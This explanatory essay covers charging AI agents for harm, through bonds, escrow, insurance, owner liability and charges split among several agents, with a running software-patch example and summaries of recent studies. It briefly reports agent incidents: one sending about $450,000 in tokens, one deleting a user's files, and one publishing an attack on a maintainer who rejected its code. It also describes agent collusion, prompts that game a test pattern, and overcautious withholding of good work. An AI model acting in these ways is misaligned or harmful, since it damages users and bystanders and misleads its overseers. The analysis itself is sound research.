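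A majority vote of three language models determined which τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs contained a violation. The vote agreed with human annotators on 27 of 30 sampled runs from τ³-bench and 24 of 30 from ClawsBench. The results also assume that somebody complains about every violation, but a real user would first have to notice it.

The rules also flagged 20 of the 298 runs without a violation, or 22 with the better logs. In one of these runs, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and gave her address in the request. The address wasn't on the permitted list, so the rule counted a helpful email as a violation.

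Such errors greatly reduce what honest agents earn. In the patch example, if 7.4% of good patches led to a charge of 100 points, an accepted good patch would earn the agent an average of 2.6 points instead of 10. The agent's threshold for proposing a patch would rise from 0.57 to 0.84.

### Harm that appears late or is disputed

Hua and colleagues also examined nine reported incidents to see which a bond could have covered. In one, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A promised limit on payments would settle that complaint without investigating why the agent sent the tokens.

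Another agent deleted files from a user's home directory with a single command. A promise could require the user's approval for the exact command, but the log wouldn't show which files the command would delete. After a software project rejected its code, a third agent reportedly published an article attacking the maintainer. No program can decide whether the article was defamatory.

A bond based on the agent's log is also a poor fit for the patch that corrupts invoices after three weeks. The log would show whether the agent ran the tests before submitting, but not the corruption, which happens later on other people's machines. The bond could therefore charge the agent for skipping tests but not for the harm. This is a negligence rule, so it would not deter an agent that always runs the tests from submitting doubtful patches.

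A provider could instead promise that no project will revert its patches within 30 days, which a program can check. But projects revert patches for many reasons, and a project that receives the payout would gain from each revert. A neutral arbitrator could decide whether the patch was at fault, but this would make the procedure slower and less predictable. Some repairs also come months after a merge, but extending the period to six months would tie up each deposit about six times as long.

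The payout is also the same whether the agent sends one stray email or a thousand. A user can collect only once per session for each promise, so further violations of that promise in the same session cost the provider nothing more. The scheme also doesn't stop a provider from tricking its own agent into a violation and collecting its own reserve before real users complain. Everyone would see the empty reserve, so the provider would lose its reputation, but the users would still go unpaid.

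### Escrow, collateral and an underwriter

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents that adds a party to take on part of the risk. The agent's fee goes into *escrow*, meaning a third party holds it until an evaluator has accepted the work.

Escrow is not enough when the agent must handle the user's money before anyone can check the result. For those jobs, the user can also pay a premium to an *underwriter*, which agrees to cover the loss. The underwriter may require the provider to lock up *collateral*, a deposit that the provider forfeits if the agent fails.

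In the paper's example, a user called Andy asks an agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. Andy puts the $2 fee in escrow and pays the underwriter a $0.20 premium, and the provider locks up $1 as a bond. If the agent loses the money, Andy gets back both the fee and the $10. The provider loses its $1 bond and the $2 fee, and the underwriter pays the other $9 of Andy's $10. At that premium, the underwriter breaks even only if the chance of failure is about 2.2%.

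The provider therefore has $3 at stake in a job that can do $10 of harm, and the user pays the premium. A riskier agent should become more expensive to hire and lose customers to safer ones, but only if the underwriter can tell which agents are riskier.

An escrowed fee also does little about downstream harm. Hua, Peng and colleagues treat tax filing as a job in which the user can lose only the fee, though they note that an error can lead to penalties and audits. If the evaluator accepts a faulty return, the agent collects its fee months before the tax office finds the mistake.

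The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium matched the underwriter's expected loss, users bought cover for 45% of the jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. With the premium doubled, users covered 13% of the jobs and their average loss fell by 24%.

These figures depend on invented inputs, such as the assumption that providers become much less willing to post collateral as the amount rises. Each agent's failure rate was also fixed, so collateral could not make agents more careful and could only stop jobs from going ahead. Hardly any job in the simulation was more likely to fail than to succeed, so most of the jobs collateral stopped would have gone well.

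### When the agent can lose only 30 points

No charge can take more than the agent or its owner has. Lawyers call someone who can't pay for the harm they cause *judgment-proof*, because a court's judgment against them has little effect. Shavell found in 1986 that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to be careful or to avoid risky activities.

In the patch example, an agent that can lose at most 30 points has a threshold of 0.14 instead of 0.57, and raising the official charge from 100 to 1,000 does not change this. If patches range evenly from certainly bad to certainly good, the average benefit to users at the 0.14 threshold is zero, because the harm from the bad patches cancels the value of the good ones.

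Verifiable agent insurance can have the same limit. The provider chooses the size of its reserve, and once the reserve is empty, later complaints are on hold until somebody adds money. A provider that doesn't intend to add any can then lose only its reputation.

The table compares several ways of dealing with an agent that owns only 30 points.

| Arrangement | Proposing threshold | Average benefit to users per patch written |
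|---|---|---|
| The agent can lose 30 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| The project also holds back the reward until the complaint period ends | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| An insurer covers the full charge for one flat premium | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| The agent can lose 30, but somebody traces every harm | 0.40 | 1.62 |
| An insurer sets the premium separately for each patch | 0.57 | 1.93 |
| Somebody else puts up a bond of 100 for the agent and bears its losses as the agent would | 0.57 | 1.93 |

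Holding back the reward helps because it gives the agent another 10 points to lose. Better tracing also helps, because a small loss deters more when it is certain. Even then, the right charge would be 50 points, which is more than this agent has.

Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that limited assets can also encourage some kinds of care. An owner with 30 points who spends 10 on testing has only 20 left for victims to claim, so victims bear part of the cost of testing. This effect matters less when harm is unlikely, and it applies only to spending that makes harm less likely, not less severe.

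### Larger bonds

The simplest remedy is to require everyone who submits work to post a bond large enough for the full charge. Suppose each accepted patch needs a separate bond of 100 points for 30 days. A provider with 300 accepted patches a month would have 30,000 points tied up, ten times its income from those patches. Honest providers bear this expense for as long as they stay in business, as with the stakes in "Tempting the Agent".

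One reserve for all the patches requires far fewer points. If 10% of accepted patches are bad and somebody traces half of those harms, 300 patches lead to an average of 15 charges. A reserve of about 2,500 points, or roughly 8 per patch, would cover a month's charges 99% of the time.

A newcomer with the same error rate but only ten accepted patches a month would need 300 points to be as safe, or 30 per patch. That is more than three times as much per patch, because its results vary more from month to month. It also starts with less money and probably pays more to borrow.

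### Compulsory insurance

Insurance replaces a large deposit with a small regular payment. If the insurer knew each patch's chance of being good, it could charge the average cost of covering that patch. A patch with an even chance of being good would cost 7.5 points to insure. A patch at the 0.57 threshold would cost 6.4 points, which is what it earns on average. The agent would therefore submit the same patches as an agent that could pay the full charge.

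An owner with 30 points would not buy this cover voluntarily. Going uninsured with the even-chance patch costs an average of only 2.25 points, because most of the charge goes unpaid. Trout therefore argues that insurance can correct the judgment-proof problem only if the law requires it.

Insurance can also make owners less careful, since somebody else pays for their mistakes. Insurers can counter this with deductibles, inspections and lower premiums for safer customers. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asks when these measures outweigh the harm from reduced care. This is more likely for rare disasters that hurt strangers, because customers hurt by a product can already take their business elsewhere.

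The effect of insurance depends on how well the premium follows the risk. If the insurer can't tell patches apart, it has to charge the same price for all of them. In the example, the insurer breaks even at 5 points per patch, and the threshold is 0.33. Improving a patch then doesn't lower the agent's premium. A newcomer whose patches are 90% good would pay 5 points for cover that should cost 1.5, which would halve its profit until it had a track record.

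*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting premiums from the agent's log, the customer's assets and the type of task. In a simulated portfolio, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. A single price for every user of the same product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial customers paid up to $55,000 too little.

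The improvement comes partly from the test's design, because the researchers' own rules also generated the losses the premiums had to predict. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 loss estimates they reviewed, but there is no history of real claims to check them against. The method also needs an agent with a defined role and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable, because an insurer can learn too little about its next job from its past ones.

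An accurate premium only moves a loss from one party to another, while a check before a dangerous action can prevent it. In a study of 1,000 real logs of coding agents, using the same risk estimates that set the premium to decide when to intervene cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by an estimated 72%. The logs were already complete, so the study could not show whether a higher premium would have led an owner to add such checks. Some owners would probably add them if insurers offered a discount for doing so.

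Insurance also works less well when many agents fail together. If one faulty model update breaks thousands of patches in the same week, spreading the risk over more customers doesn't help, because they all claim at once. The insurer then needs limits on its payouts, cover from other insurers or a government guarantee.

The best evidence that requirements of this kind change behaviour comes from environmental law. Trout cites two studies, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) on large, long-term hazards and Boomhower (2019) on drilling, as strong evidence that firms respond to the limit on what they can lose. Trout cites only Boomhower for the further claim that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

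The evidence from drilling is encouraging but narrow support for insuring AI agents. Authorities can ask a driller for proof of cover because the driller works at a known site. A coding agent can submit patches from anywhere, so the projects that receive them would have to check that the agent has cover.

According to Trout, the theory slightly favours requiring owners to hold a minimum amount of money when they mainly control how likely harm is, and requiring insurance when they mainly control how severe it is. For example, more testing makes a bad patch less likely, while releasing it to a few customers first makes the harm smaller. Either requirement keeps out some honest newcomers, who may lack the savings to meet the minimum or the track record to get insurance.

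### Charging the owner

The remaining remedy is to charge the developer that trained the agent or the operator that deployed it. A large, well-funded company pays little in advance, because it can cover a bad patch without posting a bond and spread the cost over all its customers. A hobbyist who publishes a coding agent, however, would risk their savings. A start-up with 30 points is as judgment-proof as its agent, so its customers may still ask for a bond or insurance.

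Many legal scholars would charge only people and companies, because they are the ones who can retrain an agent, restrict its permissions or withdraw it. Charging the owner can also work when the agent ignores penalties, as many models did in the experiments on stated penalties. Arbel and colleagues cite several versions of this view in "How to Count AIs". Jack Balkin holds that when AI causes harm, the law's main question is how to divide rights and duties among people. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems restrain agents, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy them.

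Arbel and colleagues agree that owners should often pay, but think this is not enough. They compare an agent with a shop employee who commits murder at work. If the law could punish only the employer, it would miss the employee, who knew of the plan and could most easily have prevented the murder. An agent's owner likewise can't predict all its decisions, and checking each one would cost more than the agent saves. Some owners are also abroad, dead or unable to pay.

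### Companies run by agents

Their alternative is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued. The agent in charge would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Every signed action would count as the company's own, so the company could not escape a claim by arguing that a lower-level agent had exceeded its instructions.

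Because a court could take the A-corp's money, the agent in charge would have a reason to prevent harm and to be careful about which other agents it trusted. A-corps whose agents worked against each other would tend to run out of money and disappear.

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, would ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that every A-corp would have a publicly registered human owner, which would make its actions easier to trace than those of an unregistered agent. Maarten Herbosch sees little need for a new kind of legal person while agents are limited and need constant human consultation. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are quickly becoming more independent.

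The judgment-proof problem is more serious. By default, the owner of an A-corp would have limited liability and could lose only what the company is worth. An owner who put 30 points into an A-corp and regularly withdrew the profits would have recreated the agent with a threshold of 0.14.

Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. Owners would also remain liable for harmful instructions and for negligence in creating the agent. Customers might refuse to deal with a company that couldn't pay for its mistakes. That last safeguard doesn't protect strangers, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, because someone like a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no chance to check the company's accounts beforehand.

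They defend limited liability partly as a way to encourage people to register their agents. They also argue that charging an owner who could not practicably have prevented a harm deters nothing. Shavell's distinction between care and volume suggests that it can deter harm, because an owner who can't check every patch can still decide how many agents to run, on which projects and with what permissions. If an agent's patches do more harm than good on average, an owner who is charged for all the harm will shut it down, while one who can lose only 30 points may keep it running.

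The case for charging owners is stronger for today's agents. An A-corp is supposed to influence agents through the resources they could lose, but the budget experiments found little sign that agents take such losses into account, whereas owners can respond to them. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability for owners if experience showed a need for it. A registry could also refuse to register any A-corp without insurance for harm to strangers. Victims would then be paid even if the company had no assets, and the owner would face higher premiums after each proved failure.

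## Dividing the charge among several agents

Charging the owner works only if it is clear whose agent caused the harm. Suppose three agents from three companies produce a billing patch together. A planner writes the specification, a coder writes the patch, and a tester writes the tests that the patch must pass. The specification doesn't mention foreign currencies, the coder rounds every converted amount down, and the tester tests only dollar invoices. The project merges the patch, which corrupts foreign customers' invoices for three weeks.

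Any one of the three agents could have prevented the harm. Even complete logs, which the companies may keep private, wouldn't show what fraction of the harm to attribute to the planner, because it resulted from all three agents' choices together.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that the same difficulty arises when agents collude, for example to keep prices high. Investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but it is much harder to tell which weights or training episodes led a group of agents to coordinate. Severe penalties may also discourage useful cooperation.

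One option is to charge each agent for something it visibly does. In an experiment that Idowu and colleagues describe, agents learned to set prices and paid a penalty whenever their price was above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. It would be harder to base a charge on the care that went into a specification, because care is not as easy to observe as a price.

### Splitting the charge equally

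Splitting the charge of 100 equally among three agents avoids deciding who was at fault. But if each agent still earns 10 points for an accepted patch, a charge of 33 lowers each agent's threshold from 0.57 to 0.18. Splitting the reward as well restores the threshold to 0.57, but gives each agent much less reason to take care. The last column of the table shows what an agent gains by raising the patch's chance of being good from 0.6 to 0.8, an improvement worth 4.2 points to users.

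| Each agent's reward for acceptance | Each agent's charge for traced harm | Proposing threshold | Each agent's gain from the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3 | 0.18 | 2.2 |
| 3.3 | 33.3 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.57 | 4.2 |

If the improvement takes one agent 3 points' worth of computing time, the agent will make it only when it faces the full reward and the full charge. The three agents then lose 300 points in total for a harm that a single agent would lose 100 points for.

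Economists call this problem *moral hazard in teams*. Holmstrom (*Moral Hazard in Teams*, 1982) showed that no rule that only divides a team's output among its members can make all of them take full care. The result applies when members can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort (Border, *Moral hazard in teams*, 2004, notes on the proof).

The main step of the argument is short. Let *x* be the value of the output, and let *s*₁(*x*), *s*₂(*x*) and *s*₃(*x*) be the three agents' shares, so that

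*s*₁(*x*) + *s*₂(*x*) + *s*₃(*x*) = *x*

Extra care that raises *x* by 1 point is worthwhile for the team if it costs less than 1 point. An agent is certain to take such care only if its own share rises by the full point. For all three to do so, the shares would have to rise by 3 points in total, but there is only 1 more point to divide. An unequal split doesn't solve the problem. If the coder bears the whole charge, it has enough reason to be careful, but the planner and the tester have none.

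### An outsider who keeps the penalties

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who can run a scheme that does not balance the budget. For example, the outsider could pay everyone in full if the output is as good as full care would have made it, and otherwise pay nobody and keep the money. A careless member then risks its whole payment instead of a fraction of the loss. Charging each of the three agents 100 points applies the same principle.

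This is expensive for whoever pays the rewards. Submitting a patch with an 80% chance of being good benefits users by an average of 4.8 points before any payments. Each of the three agents also earns 4.8 on average, for a total of 14.4, so the project would lose 9.6 points per patch. It could recover the money by charging each agent a fixed monthly fee, but not by charging a fee for each patch without raising the threshold.

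The outsider must also have no influence over whether the team fails. If the project itself received the charges, then for each accepted bad patch it would give out 30 points in rewards and suffer 40 in harm but collect an average of 150 in charges, a net gain of 80 points. The charges should therefore go to a separate fund, as with a single agent, though the conflict of interest is much larger here.

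Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work for risk-averse members, but that risk aversion makes a different scheme possible. This "massacre" contract punishes all but one randomly chosen member when the result is poor. The contract balances the budget, so the spared member gains what the others lose. People who dislike risk may work hard to avoid such a lottery. But standard training encourages agents to care only about their average reward, and the lottery would give such agents no extra incentive.

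### Whether language models take less care when they share the benefit

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a two-player game to test whether language models respond to their share of a team's reward. Each agent has a list of options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can check which one. An agent that checks is charged a fee *k* and also gives up 0.35 points it could have earned on its own task.

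In the most controlled version, a scripted partner ensured that the team succeeded if the model checked and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 point in total, and the model received a stated share *α* of it. Checking therefore paid the model only when

*α* > 0.35 + *k*

With equal shares and a fee of 0.2, for example, an agent that checks gives up 0.55 points and earns the team 1 point, but its own share is only 0.5 points.

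Malenfant varied the share at nine fees, with 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 began checking at shares close to those predicted, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when checking would lose it 0.05 points, and always checked when checking would gain it 0.05. This is a much clearer response to stated payoffs than Wang and colleagues found for abstention, probably because the models didn't have to estimate their own chance of being wrong.

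Some models checked even when doing so lowered their own score. Fable 5 did this in 97.9% of such cases and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both worked out the payoffs correctly. Their explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent. But a developer couldn't rely on this behavior. In the full game, without scripted partners, Fable 5 checked only 26.7% of the time at a fee of 0.10, and its team never succeeded.

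### Charging each agent for the difference it made

The alternative to dividing the harm is to work out how much better off everyone else would have been if a particular agent had acted differently. This is the idea behind the *Clarke payment*, which the economist Edward Clarke devised for decisions about public projects.

Suppose a new road would be worth 30 points to one resident, but its noise would leave the neighbours 20 points worse off. The town asks everyone what the road is worth to them and builds it if the total is positive. Without this resident, the town wouldn't build it, so the resident's answer leaves the neighbours 20 points worse off, and the Clarke payment is 20. The resident still gains 10. A resident who valued the road at only 15 could get it built by claiming 30, but would end up 5 points worse off than by answering truthfully.

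Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses the same comparison in *difference rewards*. Let *G* be the total reward to everyone. Agent *i* receives

*D*ᵢ = *G*(what all agents did) − *G*(the same, but with a default action by agent *i*)

Agent *i*'s actions don't affect the second term, so any action that raises the total raises the agent's own reward by the same amount.

For example, suppose the tester can spend 2 points on better tests that save users an average of 3.2 points, like the closer review in the earlier example. The tester writes the tests under a difference reward, which credits it with the full 3.2 points, but not under an equal split, which credits it with about 1.1.

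The table shows the charges for a harm of 40 points in three cases, with ordinary careful work as the default action. It leaves out the reward for acceptance and assumes that somebody traces every harm. With the patch example's detection probability of 0.5 and reward of 10, each charge of 40 would become 100.

| What went wrong | Planner pays | Coder pays | Tester pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
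| The coder made an error that careful tests would have missed | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| The coder made an error, and the tester left out a test that would have caught it | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| The planner and the coder each made an error that careful tests would have missed, and either error alone would have corrupted the same invoices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the tester has left out a test, the charges total twice the harm, because either agent could have prevented all of it. The project can't return all 80 to the team without weakening the incentives, so it again needs an outsider to keep the money.

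When the planner and the coder both make errors, neither pays, because correcting only one error would have changed nothing. If being careful costs each agent 3 points, neither has a reason to start while the other stays careless. If both were careful, neither would have a reason to stop, since a single careless agent would pay 40, but the rule doesn't move two careless agents to that outcome. Judging each agent's action as if everyone else had been careful solves this problem, because each careless agent then pays 40.

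### What the calculation requires

To calculate these charges, a project has to know what each agent did, what careful work would have looked like, how the other agents would have responded to that work, and how much harm would have followed. It can answer part of this by running the old patch against the missing test. Knowing what the coder would have written from a better specification is harder, and the project can't rerun three weeks of customer billing to measure the harm that would have resulted.

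A simulation makes the comparison much easier. Malenfant used one to develop CREDIT, a method for improving agents' prompts. CREDIT creates four versions of each episode that look identical to the agents but have different hidden unsafe options. It replays each version with and without the agent's check, then subtracts the best score without the check from the score with it. The agent gets credit only if checking helped in all four versions, and the credit equals the smallest of the four gains.

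The alternative was a standard prompt optimiser that rewarded the overall game score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, this raised the team's success rate from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate of checks fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimised prompts relied on the most attractive option always being the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%. Reversing the pattern reduced it to zero.

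With prompts from CREDIT, however, the agents kept checking under all three patterns. Muse and Opus 4.8 completed the whole task almost every time, but three smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received. In software, a team charged only for visible failures may likewise learn the patterns in one set of tests instead of learning to check its work.

### Contracts between agents

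The agents could also agree among themselves on the charges. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. If all the others accept, the contract is binding. Agents can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Whatever the other agent does, defecting saves an agent 1 point and makes the other lose 2 more. A contract that transfers 1.5 points from a defector to the other agent makes cooperating always the better choice, and both agents do better by signing it.

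Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if everyone can observe the full state of the game and the available contracts are flexible enough, the agents will always reach the highest possible total reward. The transfers add up to zero, which is consistent with Holmstrom's result because the transfers depend on what each agent did. A contract among the planner, coder and tester would also need information about what each of them did. If it depended only on whether the invoices were right, the free-riding would return.

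The experiments used two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, but the apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing. The contract gave agents up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste they removed. In another, Emergency Merge, an ambulance that loses 100 points per time step can give points to the cars ahead, which lose only 1 per step, in exchange for letting it through.

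The comparison groups were agents trained separately, agents that could give each other reward without a contract, and a single controller trained to run all the agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts led to the highest possible total reward for every group size. In the three more complex games, contracts combined with a special training procedure did at least as well as the single controller in almost every case. They did worse than separate training in Harvest with two agents, where there was enough food for both and little conflict to resolve.

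In the theory, the agent that proposes the contract keeps all the gains from it. If two or more agents can propose contracts, the result may no longer be the best. The researchers also designed each set of possible contracts by hand. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also uses contracts that transfer reward rather than require actions, partly because required actions can be harder to specify and enforce. But somebody still has to decide which events trigger a transfer, and it is hard to write a rule that identifies careless specifications.

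### Taxes set by a learning planner

In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) replaced the contract with a Pigouvian tax that a separate *tax planner* learns. The planner observes the whole state of the game and every agent's action, then taxes some agents and pays allowances to others. Its own reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards.

LOPT measures an agent's effect on welfare by comparing the best possible total with the total when that agent does what it did and all the others act optimally. This avoids charging two careless agents zero. But both totals include the agent's own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one defection lowers the total by 1 point, exactly what the defector gains, so a tax of 1 would leave the agent indifferent between defecting and cooperating. The right tax is the 2 points that the other agent loses. The experiments don't depend on this detail, because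 the planner learns its taxes by trial and error.

In one game, Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points by opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1 point. The best possible total is 9 when one agent must pull the lever and 8 when two must. Agents trained with LOPT reached both totals and escaped in a single step. Agents trained only on their own rewards failed completely. LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to reward each other, came close to the best total but was less stable.

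LOPT also came close to the best total in Cleanup with two agents, on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares, where LIO failed to learn an efficient strategy. With five agents on an 18 × 25 map, it did better than three other learning methods. In one episode, one agent cleaned full time and received large allowances, two only harvested and paid heavy taxes, and two did both.

These results show that a planner can learn useful charges without anyone calculating the harm in advance. But the planner must observe every action and try many charges, and the damage must soon show up in the total reward. No such planner oversees three companies' agents, and the invoices go wrong only weeks after the merge.

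### Stakes that buy influence over training

A more recent scheme charges agents when they depart from an agreed plan. In *BE-CTDE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained eight simulated robots to navigate a 40 × 40 grid while three or five of them deliberately got in the way. Every 32 steps, the system compared each robot's move with the one the shared policy recommended. At the end of an episode, it flagged robots whose total deviation was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

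A flagged robot lost its stake of 1 token. The others got their stakes back, plus 0.1 token and, in some versions, a share of the forfeited stakes. A robot's remaining balance determined how much its experience counted in the next update of the shared policy, so a robot that lost enough tokens had no further influence.

With eight robots, three of them disruptive, BE-CTDE got all the honest robots to their goals in 100% of test episodes. SCRIMP, the method it builds on, had a success rate of zero when trained without any defence. But a version that flagged robots without penalizing them reached 96% to 97%, so the penalties can't explain most of the improvement.

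The stakes reduced collisions compared with flagging alone. The largest reduction was from 37.1% of time steps to 24.0%, in tests with 64 robots, 62.5% of them disruptive. Redistributing the forfeited stakes worked better than destroying them. With 32 honest robots, it cut collisions from 20.4% to 11.6% in the best case. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

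Giving the forfeited tokens to the other robots shifted influence towards honest robots faster. However, the disruptive robots followed fixed behaviour and could not respond to a penalty, so the experiment tested whether stakes can limit the influence of bad agents, as a budget deduction does, and not whether they deter bad behaviour. The success of redistribution is therefore not evidence against Holmstrom's case for an outsider.

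The rule for flagging would also fail in a small team. Each deviating agent raises the average and the standard deviation that the system judges it against. As a result, the system can flag at most two robots in a group of eight and none in a group of three, so it could never charge the planner, the coder or the tester. Honest agents also need protection from false flags, because without redistribution, a robot flagged more than about 9% of the time loses tokens on average.

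### Repeating the disputed step

Zhao (2026), in *SYLVA*, proposes finding the agent at fault more directly, by having other agents repeat its work. The scheme is a market in which agents from different owners complete a job in sequence. In Zhao's example, one agent converts an invoice's currency, another calculates the tariff, another adds a reserve for risk, and the last prepares the payment.

Each agent deposits a stake and signs a receipt containing a fingerprint of its input. If the customer rejects the finished invoice, at least three other agents repeat the disputed steps from the same inputs. An agent loses part of its stake if at least two thirds of those agents agree on a different output. Agents that did their steps correctly still get paid.

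Recording the inputs is essential, because an agent that correctly processes a wrong figure will produce a wrong result. In a demonstration, the tariff agent made up a tax of $115.38 when the correct amount was $134.98. The later steps used that figure, but their outputs were right for the input they received, so only the tariff agent lost part of its stake.

Charging everyone for a failed job can drive out good agents. Suppose each agent's score rises by 1 when a job succeeds and falls by 1 when it fails, and *F* is the chance that some other step goes wrong. An agent that never makes mistakes then has an average score of

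1 − 2*F*

which is negative when *F* is above one half. If the other three steps are each right 75% of the time, *F* is 0.58 and the perfect agent averages −0.16. A market that selects agents by score would stop using it.

Zhao compared the two rules in a simulated market of 64 agents and a market of 32 agents that made live calls to a DeepSeek model. The table shows how often accurate agents paid for another agent's mistake, and how many jobs succeeded late in the run.

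| Market | Wrongful penalties, everyone charged | Wrongful penalties, SYLVA | Jobs completed, everyone charged | Jobs completed, SYLVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 simulated agents | 21.7% | 2.0% | 13.7% | 83.4% |
| 32 agents with live model calls | 13.3% | 2.0% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

Wrongful penalties were lower by a factor of 10.8 in the simulation and 6.8 with live calls. The effect on completed jobs differed greatly between the two. In the simulation, generalist agents got each step right 72% of the time, so wrongly penalised specialists lost work to them. In the live market, the alternatives almost always failed, so the specialists kept getting work despite their penalties.

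### Abstaining without a penalty

SYLVA also lets an agent decline a step outside its expertise without losing any of its stake, and the market passes the step to another agent. SYLVA's payoffs match the three-outcome reward used in training, with a penalty of 0.6, so in the version that runs on a blockchain, an agent should attempt a step only when its chance of success is above 37.5%. In the experiments, agents also earned 0.08 for abstaining, which raised this cut-off to 42.5%. The blockchain version stops paying agents its small fee for abstaining once they abstain on more than 40% of requests, so that they can't collect it without ever doing any work.

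When Zhao penalised abstention like a failure, wrongful penalties in the live market rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. In the simulation, the rate stayed about the same, but the market took 492 jobs instead of 172 to move nearly all its work away from agents that made up answers. The cut-off comes from the chosen rewards, not from a measurement of harm. In the patch example without a gate, the right cut-off was 80%.

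### How far the replay results carry over

Zhao designed the market that the evidence comes from, including its agents, its invoices and the ways they could fail. In both large experiments, the program that assigned blame used the correct result for each step, with set error rates, instead of votes among other agents. The live market used only 24 invoices and one language model. A separate blockchain test did use a vote of three agents, but it had 19 transactions, only one of which penalised an agent.

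A real vote could go wrong in ways that these experiments don't measure. Zhao acknowledges that after a tax rule changes, the first agent to apply the new rule may lose its stake because the others still apply the old one. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake and clear each other.

Judging an agent by what its peers would have done is effectively a negligence rule. If most coders would have rounded the foreign amounts down, the coder is not charged, and if most planners would also have forgotten about currencies, the planner isn't either. The invoices are still wrong, but neither agent has a reason to do better than its peers. One advantage of the rule over difference rewards is that when two agents each make an error that would have caused the whole harm, repeating each step separately can catch both.

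SYLVA is also harder to apply to software, because it checks whether agents produce identical outputs. That works for a tax calculation, but three competent coders will write three different patches. A project could instead write a test that reproduces the corrupted invoices, ask three other agents to write the patch from the same specification, and charge the original coder if most of their patches pass. Each dispute would require at least three extra patches, so this makes sense only for large harms. The project would also have to hold the stakes until the harm appeared, whereas SYLVA pays its agents as soon as the customer accepts the job.

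## When a charge makes agents too cautious

An agent is too cautious when it withholds an output whose expected benefit to everyone exceeds its expected harm. In the patch example, it is too cautious if it withholds a patch with more than a 0.57 chance of being good. Withholding a patch with a 0.4 chance is justified, even if the patch would have worked, because the agent can judge only by what it knows at the time. An agent that withholds because it can't write a good patch isn't being cautious, and lowering its charge would only lead it to submit bad patches.

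### Measuring excessive caution

In all three cases, a project sees a bug report with no patch attached, so somebody has to look at the withheld work to tell the cases apart. The project could ask the agent to keep the patches it decides not to submit, then test a random sample of them the way it tests submitted patches.

The sample measures how much good work the agent withholds, which the usual two measures, coverage and the error rate, leave out. Coverage is the share of tasks on which the agent submits something, and the error rate is the share of those submissions that are bad. Suppose the charge in the patch example rises from the right level of 100 to 300, and the patches' chances of being good are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Coverage falls from 43% to 18%, and the error rate falls from 21% to 9%. The higher charge is worse for users despite the lower error rate, because the patches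 that the agent newly withholds have an average chance of 70% of being good, and each would have benefited users by about 2.6 points.

### Wrongful charges and other causes

A charge of 300 is simply too high. A charge of the right size can also make an agent too cautious if it sometimes falls on good work. Let *w* be the share of accepted good patches that the project wrongly blames for some harm. At a charge of 100, these mistakes take 0.9 × *w* × 100 points off the agent's average return on a good patch, and the proposing threshold becomes

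12 / (21 − 90*w*)

| Accepted good patches wrongly charged | Proposing threshold | Average benefit to users per patch written |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 1.93 |
| 2% | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| 10% | None: no submission is profitable | 0 |

If 10% of good patches are charged by mistake, an accepted good patch earns 10 points and loses an average of 10, so the agent gains nothing even from a patch that is certain to be good. The threshold for submitting is this sensitive to mistakes because the charge is ten times the reward. A larger detection multiplier makes it more sensitive. If only a tenth of harms are traced, the right charge is 500 points, and mistakes on 2% of good patches are enough to stop every submission.

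A project could easily reach error rates this high. If it charged for every later bug fix in the same files, it would wrongly charge about 19% of good merges, based on data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. That would be more than enough to stop every submission.

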